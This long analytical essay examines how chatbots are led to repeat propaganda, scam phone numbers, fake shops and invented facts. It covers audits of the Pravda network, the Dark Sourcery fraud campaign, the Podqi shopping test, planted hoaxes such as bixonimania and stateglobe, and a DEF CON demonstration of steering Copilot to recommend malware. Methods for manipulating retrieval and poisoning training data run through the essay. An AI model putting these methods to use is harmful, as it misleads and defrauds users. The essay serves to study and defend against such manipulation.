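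Better evidence of intent comes from other Russian operations. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The agency planned Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

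These documents leave little doubt that some Russian operators want to influence chatbots. But they concern a different contractor from TigerWeb, and a proposal written to win funding is poor evidence that the method works. The idea is also not limited to Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published over half a million words in nine days. The Guardian called this an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments.

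### NewsGuard's audit

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known test of the network's effect. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. The chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity.

NewsGuard used three prompts for each claim. One was a neutral question, and another assumed that the claim was true. In the third, NewsGuard posed as a user who wanted to produce misinformation and sometimes tried to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 per cent repeated the claim, 48.2 per cent debunked it and 18.2 per cent did neither.

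One prompt was a question about why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. Six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, although the platform had never been available in Ukraine. One of them gave three Pravda articles as its sources.

NewsGuard's figure of one in three counts answers that repeated a false claim with only a warning to be cautious, as well as answers that stated it as fact. The figure also combines ordinary questions with deliberate attempts to obtain falsehoods, so it does not measure how often a typical user would see false claims.

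It also doesn't measure the influence of Pravda's own pages. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim contained no link to the network. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Pravda also copies claims that others have published, so a chatbot can find the same claim on RT or a fake local news site.

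NewsGuard also wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. That number is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how many articles the network publishes in a year. In its own audit, NewsGuard found links to 92 different Pravda articles.

### A second audit with a much lower rate

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not publishing all of them or its full coding scheme. For their own test, on 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Every prompt also asked for an explanation and a list of sources with links.

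The team took five questions from NewsGuard's report. It also used three general questions about well-known claims that major media had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five more about details found only in Pravda stories, such as those about supposed American weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 14 of these came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) linked to Pravda, 28 from Copilot and 6 from Grok-2. None of Gemini's answers linked to Pravda, including the 14 that supported a false claim.

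Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, ten described conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified, and nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one included a warning that Pravda itself was known for spreading disinformation. Readers of the other 29 might have rejected the claim and still trusted the site.

The specific questions produced 20 of the 34 links, NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the general questions produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, since successful grooming should have produced links for all kinds of questions.

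The overall rate of 8 per cent depends strongly on which chatbots the team tested and how many questions of each kind it asked. Copilot included Pravda links in half of its answers to the five specific questions, while none of the four chatbots included any in their answers to the general questions.

The pattern is less certain than it would be with 416 independent answers, because chatbots tend to answer the same question in the same way each time. Copilot, for example, linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. The answers cover 52 combinations of chatbot and question, and five of these produced Pravda links. If those five had been spread at random among the 52, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none involved a general question. The researchers call their study preliminary, and on its own it offers only modest support for their explanation.

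The study also does not establish why the specific questions drew Pravda links. The team did not count how many reliable pages covered each topic. It modelled the specific questions on Pravda stories, so search engines may have ranked those stories highly because the wording matched, as well as because there were few competing pages. Two of the five specific questions produced no Pravda links, so a narrow question was not enough to produce them.

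Timing and the wording of the question may explain part of the gap between the audits. In April, none of the 32 answers about the supposed Truth Social ban linked to Pravda. The researchers had asked whether the ban happened, which is a less leading question than why it happened. By then, NewsGuard's correction had been online for more than six weeks and may have helped to fill the void.

### Grooming can work through voids

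McKenzie Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, has used data voids to explain the problem. Her article for the legal publication Lawfare, *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), contrasts a well-covered event, the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv, with stories that few reliable outlets had examined. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about Bucha, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek identified the massacre as a Russian atrocity and rejected the Kremlin's denials.

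The chatbots did worse on claims that Ukrainian officials had spent Western aid on luxuries. The Russian influence operation Storm-1516 had spread stories about a villa in Tuscany, a hotel and casino in Cyprus, and a superyacht. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

In January 2025, Russian state media also reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the reports, the only Jepp Hansen who appeared online was an obscure nineteenth-century Danish immigrant to the United States. Anyone who searched for the name and the strike would have found mainly the false reports. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story.

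The comparison between Bucha and these stories illustrates the effect of coverage but does not isolate it. Sadeghi gives no rates for either, and a model can answer questions about Bucha from its training without searching. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a feed of debunked claims, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, her examples are consistent with the audit by Alyukov and colleagues.

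Much of the dispute comes from treating what Russian operators want and how their pages get into chatbot answers as rival explanations. Operators can want to change every answer and succeed only where their pages have no competition. The volume of articles, the neglected sites and the leaked plans are evidence about the operators' intentions, while links in chatbot answers are evidence about when their pages get through.

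Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. They think a network built to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That argument is weak when copying takes almost no effort. A network that republishes everything does not need to predict which name or village people will ask about, because it will probably already have a page on it.

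Their results do count against the strongest claims about grooming. If millions of articles had given Pravda general control over chatbot answers, the chatbots should have linked to it in response to at least some of the general questions. The researchers also warn that exaggerating the threat does harm. Kremlin contractors inflate their own influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust reliable news.

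The disagreement affects what companies should do, because blocking Pravda's domains would solve most of the problem if Pravda were the main cause. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda, but they still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sites. Blocking also works only if companies apply it. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users content from the two outlets.

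### What has reached the training data

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for the danger that Pravda's articles could change the model itself. A link to one of these articles in a chatbot's answer shows only that a search found the page, not whether the articles have changed the model.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. Those pages are still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before using it.

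DFRLab then tested what a model had memorised. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. The model reproduced a 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a different Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 archived copies of its pages. A page can therefore be archived without leaving a trace that this method detects. The method also could not settle whether Pravda's articles leave a trace, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own results support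 a more cautious forecast.

### The audits of 2026

Audits in 2026 reported rates that varied from 17 to 71 per cent, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, examined the sources cited in chatbot answers about international conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) gives its rate as 57 per cent.

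The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenaries. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard. The nonprofit Global Disinformation Index looked specifically at data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

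| Audit | Published | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | October 2025 | 13 claims, from well known to obscure | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| FDD | March 2026 | International conflicts | Cited state-aligned propaganda | 57% |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
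| NPR | August 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
| GDI | October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |

NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in July 2026. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each claim and left out the hostile prompts that NewsGuard had used in 2025. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims, compared with 48 per cent of answers in the earlier audit. Models may have improved, but the prompts, claims and scoring also changed, so the results can't show by how much.

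NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. For claims like these, a chatbot with web search may be a safer starting point than a list of links.

The Demos study covered older and smaller models, which limits what it can show about current chatbots. Miller, a co-author, puts the sample at 3,000 answers on the page *AI Manipulation*. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the version of its model in the study had since been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT. The study also revived the argument about whether Russia deliberately rigged websites to influence AI models. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, rejects the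 conclusion that it did, but accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six.

FDD's much higher rate measures how often answers cite state-aligned outlets, which they can do without repeating anything false. A speaker at FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) blamed news publishers that block AI crawlers, saying that state-aligned media then fill the gap. The model cannot retrieve the blocked articles, so a topic can be a void for a chatbot even when newspapers cover it widely.

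GDI's audit bears most directly on data voids. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Each model repeated the claim in about seven in ten answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of those answers, and Mistral in 20 per cent. Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent of those answers and Mistral in 48 per cent, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's.

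One question was about Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. A single answer therefore doesn't reliably show how a model treats such a claim.

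GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13. The sample is small, but the result resembles what NewsGuard found after some chatbots stopped citing Pravda.

GDI did not ask the same models about well-covered claims, so its high rates do not measure how much the lack of coverage contributed. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has made a closer comparison in a working paper. NPR reports that the paper found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

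None of these audits shows how often ordinary users ask questions that lead to propaganda. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. Alyukov and colleagues also think users will seldom see such answers, because a user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. The researchers propose that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, which would help test this.

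## Fake support numbers and cloned shops in chatbot answers

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about a village like Volnoye, but people with a cancelled flight or a blocked bank card need a phone number and may well ask a chatbot for one. A fraudster who targets such questions doesn't need to prime people to ask them, because customers already have a reason to. The void is also harder to notice, since it concerns a single detail of a well-known organisation. Security companies, journalists and a British consumer-protection body have found chatbots giving out scammers' phone numbers and recommending fake shops. They know much less about how many people have lost money as a result.

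### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, Israeli researchers at Vigilance Security described a campaign they named Dark Sourcery. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), fraudsters flooded the web with posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, all optimised for search engines and AI. These listed the fraudsters' phone numbers, email addresses and links as the contact details of well-known companies. The researchers' own detection system found such attacks on 374 brands, including the airlines Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel sites Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo.

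Someone who wants to change a plane ticket might ask ChatGPT or Gemini for the airline's phone number, or read the AI Overview above Google's results. In some cases, these answers have given a fraudster's number as the airline's. The person who answers at the fake call centre offers to change the ticket, then asks for card details or charges a much higher fee.

The fraudsters planted their numbers without breaking into any model. Like the Ulvexa pages, their posts only had to be online when a model searched the web. The security company Aurascape had already found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, as Gizmodo reported. Con artists had also been planting them in ordinary search results for years. Because two companies have described the same method, Vigilance is unlikely to have mistaken a few odd answers for a pattern.

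Fraudsters targeted 374 brands, but that figure doesn't measure how often chatbots gave out a fake support number. Many of the planted pages may never have reached an answer, like the low-visibility pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment.

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that this kind of misinformation fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the researchers could not reliably reproduce the results, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

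Both replies are poorly suited to this kind of fraud, though they would be reasonable for an ordinary software bug, which an engineer usually has to reproduce before fixing. If a chatbot gives out a false number in one answer out of twenty, an engineer who asks the question five times has a 77 per cent chance of never seeing it. Yet if 10,000 customers ask, about 500 will get the fraudsters' number. Guerra and colleagues saw similar variation from day to day.

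### Missing details about famous companies

The web has a huge number of pages about Delta, but few give the number to call to correct a name on a ticket. Journalists and travel writers have little reason to publish it, so the airline's own website may be the only reliable source. A company may also put its number behind several menus, use different numbers in different countries, or prefer that customers use a chat window. Similarly, a popular printer may have hundreds of reviews but hardly any pages that give the maker's support number for that model.

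A fraudster can fill this gap with one page for each combination of brand, product and problem. Each page's title can match a customer's question almost word for word, unlike that of the company's general contact page. Given Chen and Koudas's findings on such matches, the fraudster may have an advantage even over a famous website.

A false phone number is also hard for a model to detect, because one string of digits looks as plausible as another. By contrast, the claim that small aircraft are always red conflicts with what a model has learned about aircraft. If the same false number appears in a PDF, a review and a forum post, the repetition can look like confirmation.

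*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that Perplexity and Google's AI Mode each gave a company's phone number in 99 per cent of cases when asked, and ChatGPT in 97 per cent. The other responses typically stated that the model lacked current contact information or that the company had no phone support, or referred the user to the company's website. The 36 per cent in the title covers wrong numbers of every kind, so it does not measure fraud. But a model that gives a number whether or not it has a good source will also pass on one that an attacker has planted.

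Sometimes the correct answer is that a company has no support number. According to JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses*, the Indian food-delivery company Swiggy offers customer support only by chat, so any Swiggy support number in an AI answer is false. Companies rarely publish pages about services they don't offer, so the pages that do exist tend to come from people who falsely claim to offer them.

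### The Podqi shopping test

Reliable information about shops has similar gaps. A clothing brand may be well known even though few reliable pages explain which websites sell it in a particular country, or whether it has a website there. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock, Le Creuset and much smaller ones. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the questions covered the best websites for buying a brand, international delivery and regional sites.

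Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's, and in about 9 per cent of answers overall.

Podqi uses "risky" broadly, to cover shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. An abandoned domain does no harm when a chatbot mentions it, but a fraudster may take it over later, and the old answer would then lead to a working fake shop. Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a site only to warn the shopper about it.

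Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent showed it without comment and 9 per cent advised the shopper to avoid it. About one in twenty of all the answers recommended a risky site. In one of these, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were genuine.

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24 per cent of its answers that contained a risky site, more often than the other two services. About 6 per cent of all its answers still contained a risky site and no warning, while only 4 per cent of Gemini's answers contained a risky site at all. ChatGPT's warnings therefore did not make up for showing risky sites more often. If each service gave a third of the answers, which fits the overall rate, most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, and the other two warned shoppers in only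 about 3 per cent of their answers that contained a risky site.

Questions about international delivery and regional sites led to risky addresses in 16 per cent of answers. The chatbots invented some of these addresses for brands that had no regional shop. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. Thin coverage would explain both patterns, but Podqi's figures don't show how many reliable pages existed for each question.

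Netcraft, a British company that finds phishing sites and has them taken down, had earlier found a similar pattern. In its *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies. Netcraft's explanation is that smaller companies appear less often in training data, which makes a model more likely to invent their web addresses. A small company also has fewer pages to compete with a fraudster's in search results. Podqi's results fit either explanation.

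Between the two rounds of Podqi's test, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The services may have improved, or some of the bad sites may have dropped out of the search results. This drop, within a month, was larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, so the ranking of the three services may not last.

Podqi also has a commercial interest in the result. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* describes Podqi's product, which continuously scans marketplaces and social platforms for counterfeits. Podqi therefore gains from a high count of risky sites, and its wide category raises that count. But the published results also include the fall between rounds and the share of answers with warnings, which readers can use to correct the headline figures.

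Google and OpenAI responded that they were continuing to improve the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its high scores in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

### Clones of closed shops

A void can also open when a company disappears. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the larger chain Next absorbed it. Anna Jones of Ask Silver, a free service that checks possible scams, said the retailer no longer had an official website but customers were probably still searching for it. Futurism reported that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the shop when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

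This resembles the voids around outdated terms. The fraudsters only had to put up a site that looked like the real shop, without having to create demand or outrank the shop. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, Ask Silver found such fake sites on the open web as well as in AI-generated answers.

National Trading Standards, a public body that enforces consumer law in England and Wales, published the findings with Ask Silver and listed five of the clone sites, four of which imitated Russell & Bromley. Most of the addresses combined a brand's name, or a slight misspelling of it, with a word such as "official", "London" or "UK".

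The fifth site imitated Dunelm, a homeware chain that is still in business, so the closure of a shop cannot explain that case. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes another case that a closure cannot explain. When someone asked for the official website of Kohl's, a large American department-store chain, an AI search recommended a fake shop that could have stolen the customer's money or payment details. The correct address appears on many pages, so it is hard to call this a data void. Netcraft suggests that AI search has to take in new pages so quickly that it fails to filter out some bad ones.

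The same post, from a company that sells protection against phishing, predicts that attackers are "almost certain" to rely more on GEO and less on registering names they expect models to hallucinate. The Abu Dhabi experiment suggests that attackers who use GEO may gain more from posting on well-established sites than from polishing their pages.

Jones also told The Guardian that malicious data might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. In support, National Trading Standards cites research by Alexandra Souly and colleagues on how few poisoned samples an attacker needs. But ChatGPT could have recommended the cloned shops without any poisoned training data. Russell & Bromley had collapsed only a few months earlier, and a model that searched the web for its handbags would have found the clones and no official shop. A screenshot of ChatGPT's answer can't show where the clones came from, but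 asking the model the same question with web search off might. If they came from a search, taking them offline should soon remove them from the answers. If the model learned their addresses in training, it could keep recommending them, and anyone who later registered those addresses would receive the customers.

### Exposure and victims

Podqi's test measured how often a chatbot shows something harmful. It used prepared questions instead of following real shoppers, so it cannot show how many people clicked on a link or lost money. Ask Silver and Netcraft found fake shops in particular answers but did not estimate how common such answers were.

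The few known victims are known only through individual reports. Alex Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and called the number in Google's AI summary. According to Gizbot's *Scammers Are Gaming Google’s AI Overviews With Fake Support Numbers*, the person who answered sounded professional, asked for Rivlin's card details and began adding extra fees.

*When Your Voice Assistant Calls a Scammer* (2026), by the Canadian online safety education company The White Hatter, describes someone who asked Siri to call their bank and was connected to a scammer. An assistant that dials immediately leaves the customer no time to check the number against their bank card. The White Hatter blames manipulated search results as well as AI assistants, so this may have been an older kind of search fraud that reached the victim through a voice assistant.

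In both cases the victim made the call. Many people have learned to distrust a stranger who phones claiming to be from their bank, but that habit doesn't help when they dial the number themselves. The statistics may also miss such cases, because victims who believe they called the real company have no reason to suspect the chatbot. The small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that the fraud is rare.

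Most of the companies that measured the problem earn money from solving it. Vigilance, Aurascape, Netcraft and Podqi sell security or brand protection, and marketing agencies such as Seer Interactive advise companies on how they appear in AI answers. National Trading Standards has no product to sell, but it relied on Ask Silver, which gains publicity from such findings. Podqi tested only AI services, so readers can't tell from its figures whether shoppers would have been safer with ordinary search results. When NPR compared chatbots with search engines on propaganda, the chatbots did better.

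Dark Sourcery advises people to check phone numbers and payment pages on the company's official website, and Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, tells shoppers to verify a source before entering card details. This is easy for a bank or an airline, but Russell & Bromley no longer has an official site to check, and a Swiggy customer can search the real website for a support number without learning that Swiggy doesn't have one.

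## Invented facts planted by journalists, researchers and marketers

Several journalists, researchers and marketers have planted falsehoods online and then described what they did. Fraudsters have no reason to give such accounts, which let readers trace a claim from its first page into AI answers and on to other websites. Most of these falsehoods were harmless, but some kept circulating after their inventors admitted making them up.

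### A hot-dog champion within a day

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The rest of the list included real colleagues who had given permission and reporters he had made up. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write, and Gemini also repeated the claim but Claude did not.

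Germain's site had little traffic but no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. The claim appeared in chatbot answers so quickly that it can only have come through search. Schneier on Security's blog post about the stunt, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), therefore has the wrong mechanism in its title.

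Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article that put her first at a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she asked still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages now supported his claim. The BBC had published his account of the stunt, which repeated the claim in order to expose it, and several blogs had then covered it too.

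A single success proves that a trick can work but is weak evidence of how often it does. If this one worked less than 5 per cent of the time, a first attempt would very probably fail, so Germain's result is some evidence against a rate that low. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because journalists tend to publish the stunts that succeed. Notopoulos's failure became public only because she was responding to a famous success. The 31 per cent that Guerra and colleagues measured is a better guide to how often such pages get through.

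### Jokes that the models passed on

Germain's page looked like an ordinary article, but any attentive reader would recognise some of the falsehoods other people have planted. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers share papers before review, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, which draws on a report in Nature. Osmanovic Thunström also mentioned the word in a few blogs.

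A researcher made up a disease and planted it in fake papers to show her students, many of them future doctors, how a chatbot can turn loose mentions of a condition into a disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she had expected some kind of filter to stop the papers. The fictional lead author worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent city, and his name translates as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

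Chatbots suggested the condition anyway, perhaps because the papers looked like medical research. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes a researcher named Omar, who found that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads as though a doctor wrote it. Search systems also often give a model only a short extract from each page, so the model may never have received the sentence that showed the papers were fake. It is unclear whether the chatbots learned of bixonimania in training or through search. Osmanovic Thunström chose her sources with Common Crawl in mind, but she notes that chatbots also take in information from the live web.

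Members of a Reddit group post falsehoods to spoil the text that AI companies collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. In June, members wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice-president bit him. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary saying that he had died of rabies on 7 June.

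There may have been a data void here even though few people receive more news coverage than Trump. Newspapers don't usually publish articles saying that a president is still alive, so the group's posts may have been the pages that best matched the question. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts clear satire. The satire is clear to someone who reads a whole post, which also mentions superpowers and an article written in red crayon, but the summary kept only the name, the date and the cause of death.

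### How citations launder an invented figure

Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies visibility in AI answers at the marketing company Peec AI, filled a new website, stateglobe.com, with statistics that nobody had checked. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes how he combined 300 topics with 200 countries and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write a page for each pair, all in under half an hour. Every page had five key statistics and some analysis. One covered how Brazilian companies divide their search marketing budgets, a question on which there may be no good figures. In effect, the website filled tens of thousands of small data voids with made-up numbers.

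OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, which collects text for training, arrived within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. In one three-hour period it made over 5,200, while Google's main crawler made 11. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, AI crawlers had taken ten days to reach even the best-placed pages, so the delay evidently varies widely between sites. A notice on Yesilyurt's homepage told human visitors that AI had written everything, but he hid the notice from crawlers. ChatGPT therefore had less chance of spotting the fake than the chatbots that read about bixonimania.

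The results came out in October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* that the original site had about 50,000 pages, fewer than Yesilyurt gave in March, and that the total cost was about 50 dollars, including 15,000 articles added later. Google indexed almost everything within a week. Soon afterwards, two updates to its search system sharply reduced the site's visibility, as Yesilyurt had predicted. Most pages now appear in Google's results only 5 to 20 times.

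ChatGPT kept using the site. Yesilyurt counted about 72,000 requests in 30 days from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages while ChatGPT prepares an answer. That is little more than one request per page, and ChatGPT does not cite every page it fetches. But his analytics attributed more than 10,000 visits since March to ChatGPT, so many of its answers must have included a link that people clicked.

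More than 330 domains now link to stateglobe, including those of Shopify, DHL and the hosting company Bluehost. Yesilyurt says that an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication have cited the site's figures. He calls the process "citation laundering".

Suppose a stateglobe page puts search's share of Brazilian marketing budgets at 41 per cent. The model made the number up, but it comes with a country, a year and a web address. An analyst asks ChatGPT for such a figure, and it fetches the page and returns the number with a link. The analyst puts the number in a report and cites stateglobe in a footnote. A journalist then takes it from the report and credits the analyst's firm, which readers have heard of. The next person to ask a chatbot may get the number with links to the report and the news article, which look like two independent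 sources. That person would have to open the report and check its footnote to discover that both trace back to one page.

People are right to trust a figure that several independent sources report. If a source is three times as likely to report a figure when it is true as when it is false, three independent sources multiply the odds that the figure is true by $3^3 = 27$. If two of them copied the third, the odds only triple, and if the third made the number up without looking at any data, the odds don't change. A reader who counts these links as independent sources will be far too confident in the figure.

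Bixonimania gained a respectable source in the same way. Three researchers at an Indian medical institute published a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, that cited the fake preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots treat the disease as better established. Germain gives a similar explanation for beating Notopoulos, except that some of the pages that helped him were debunking his claim. A system that matches a name to a topic may count such pages as further support.

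The stateglobe figures need some caution. Peec AI's customers are companies that want to appear in AI answers, and Yesilyurt's article ends with advice on publishing statistics that models will cite. Cornelißen notes that outsiders cannot check the measurements, and that Yesilyurt studied only ChatGPT and does not name the paper or the financial group. A link also doesn't prove that the linking site repeated a false number. The laundering of bixonimania is better documented, because the journal and the institute are known.

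### Questions that do not mention the falsehood

Germain's page could mislead only people who asked about hot-dog-eating journalists, but chatbots could suggest bixonimania to users who hadn't named it. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they eventually suggested the invented disease. She knew which details would lead to that diagnosis, but a patient with tired eyes might well give the same ones.

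Marketers also try to influence answers to general questions. Lily Ray, a search specialist, told Germain that companies everywhere were influencing chatbots with simple blog posts. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 per cent of cases, used a company's own list that ranked that company first. Such a list can be free of false claims, but it uses the same technique as the hot-dog ranking. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether people call this poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their perspective.

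Attackers can also use a familiar subject to draw people towards planted instructions. At the hacker conference DEF CON 33 in August 2025, Diehl (2025) demonstrated in *Mind the Data Voids* how an attacker could tie little-used terms to genuine Microsoft topics, so that Microsoft's assistant Copilot would tell users to install software that gives the attacker control of their computers. *Exploiting data voids to weaponize Microsoft Copilot for malware distribution* stresses that employees would be inclined to trust such advice because it appears to come from Microsoft. This attack could compromise a company's computers, whereas most of the other demonstrations risked only a mistaken belief. But an employee would have to ask about the right subject and follow the instructions, and a 20-minute talk cannot show how many would.

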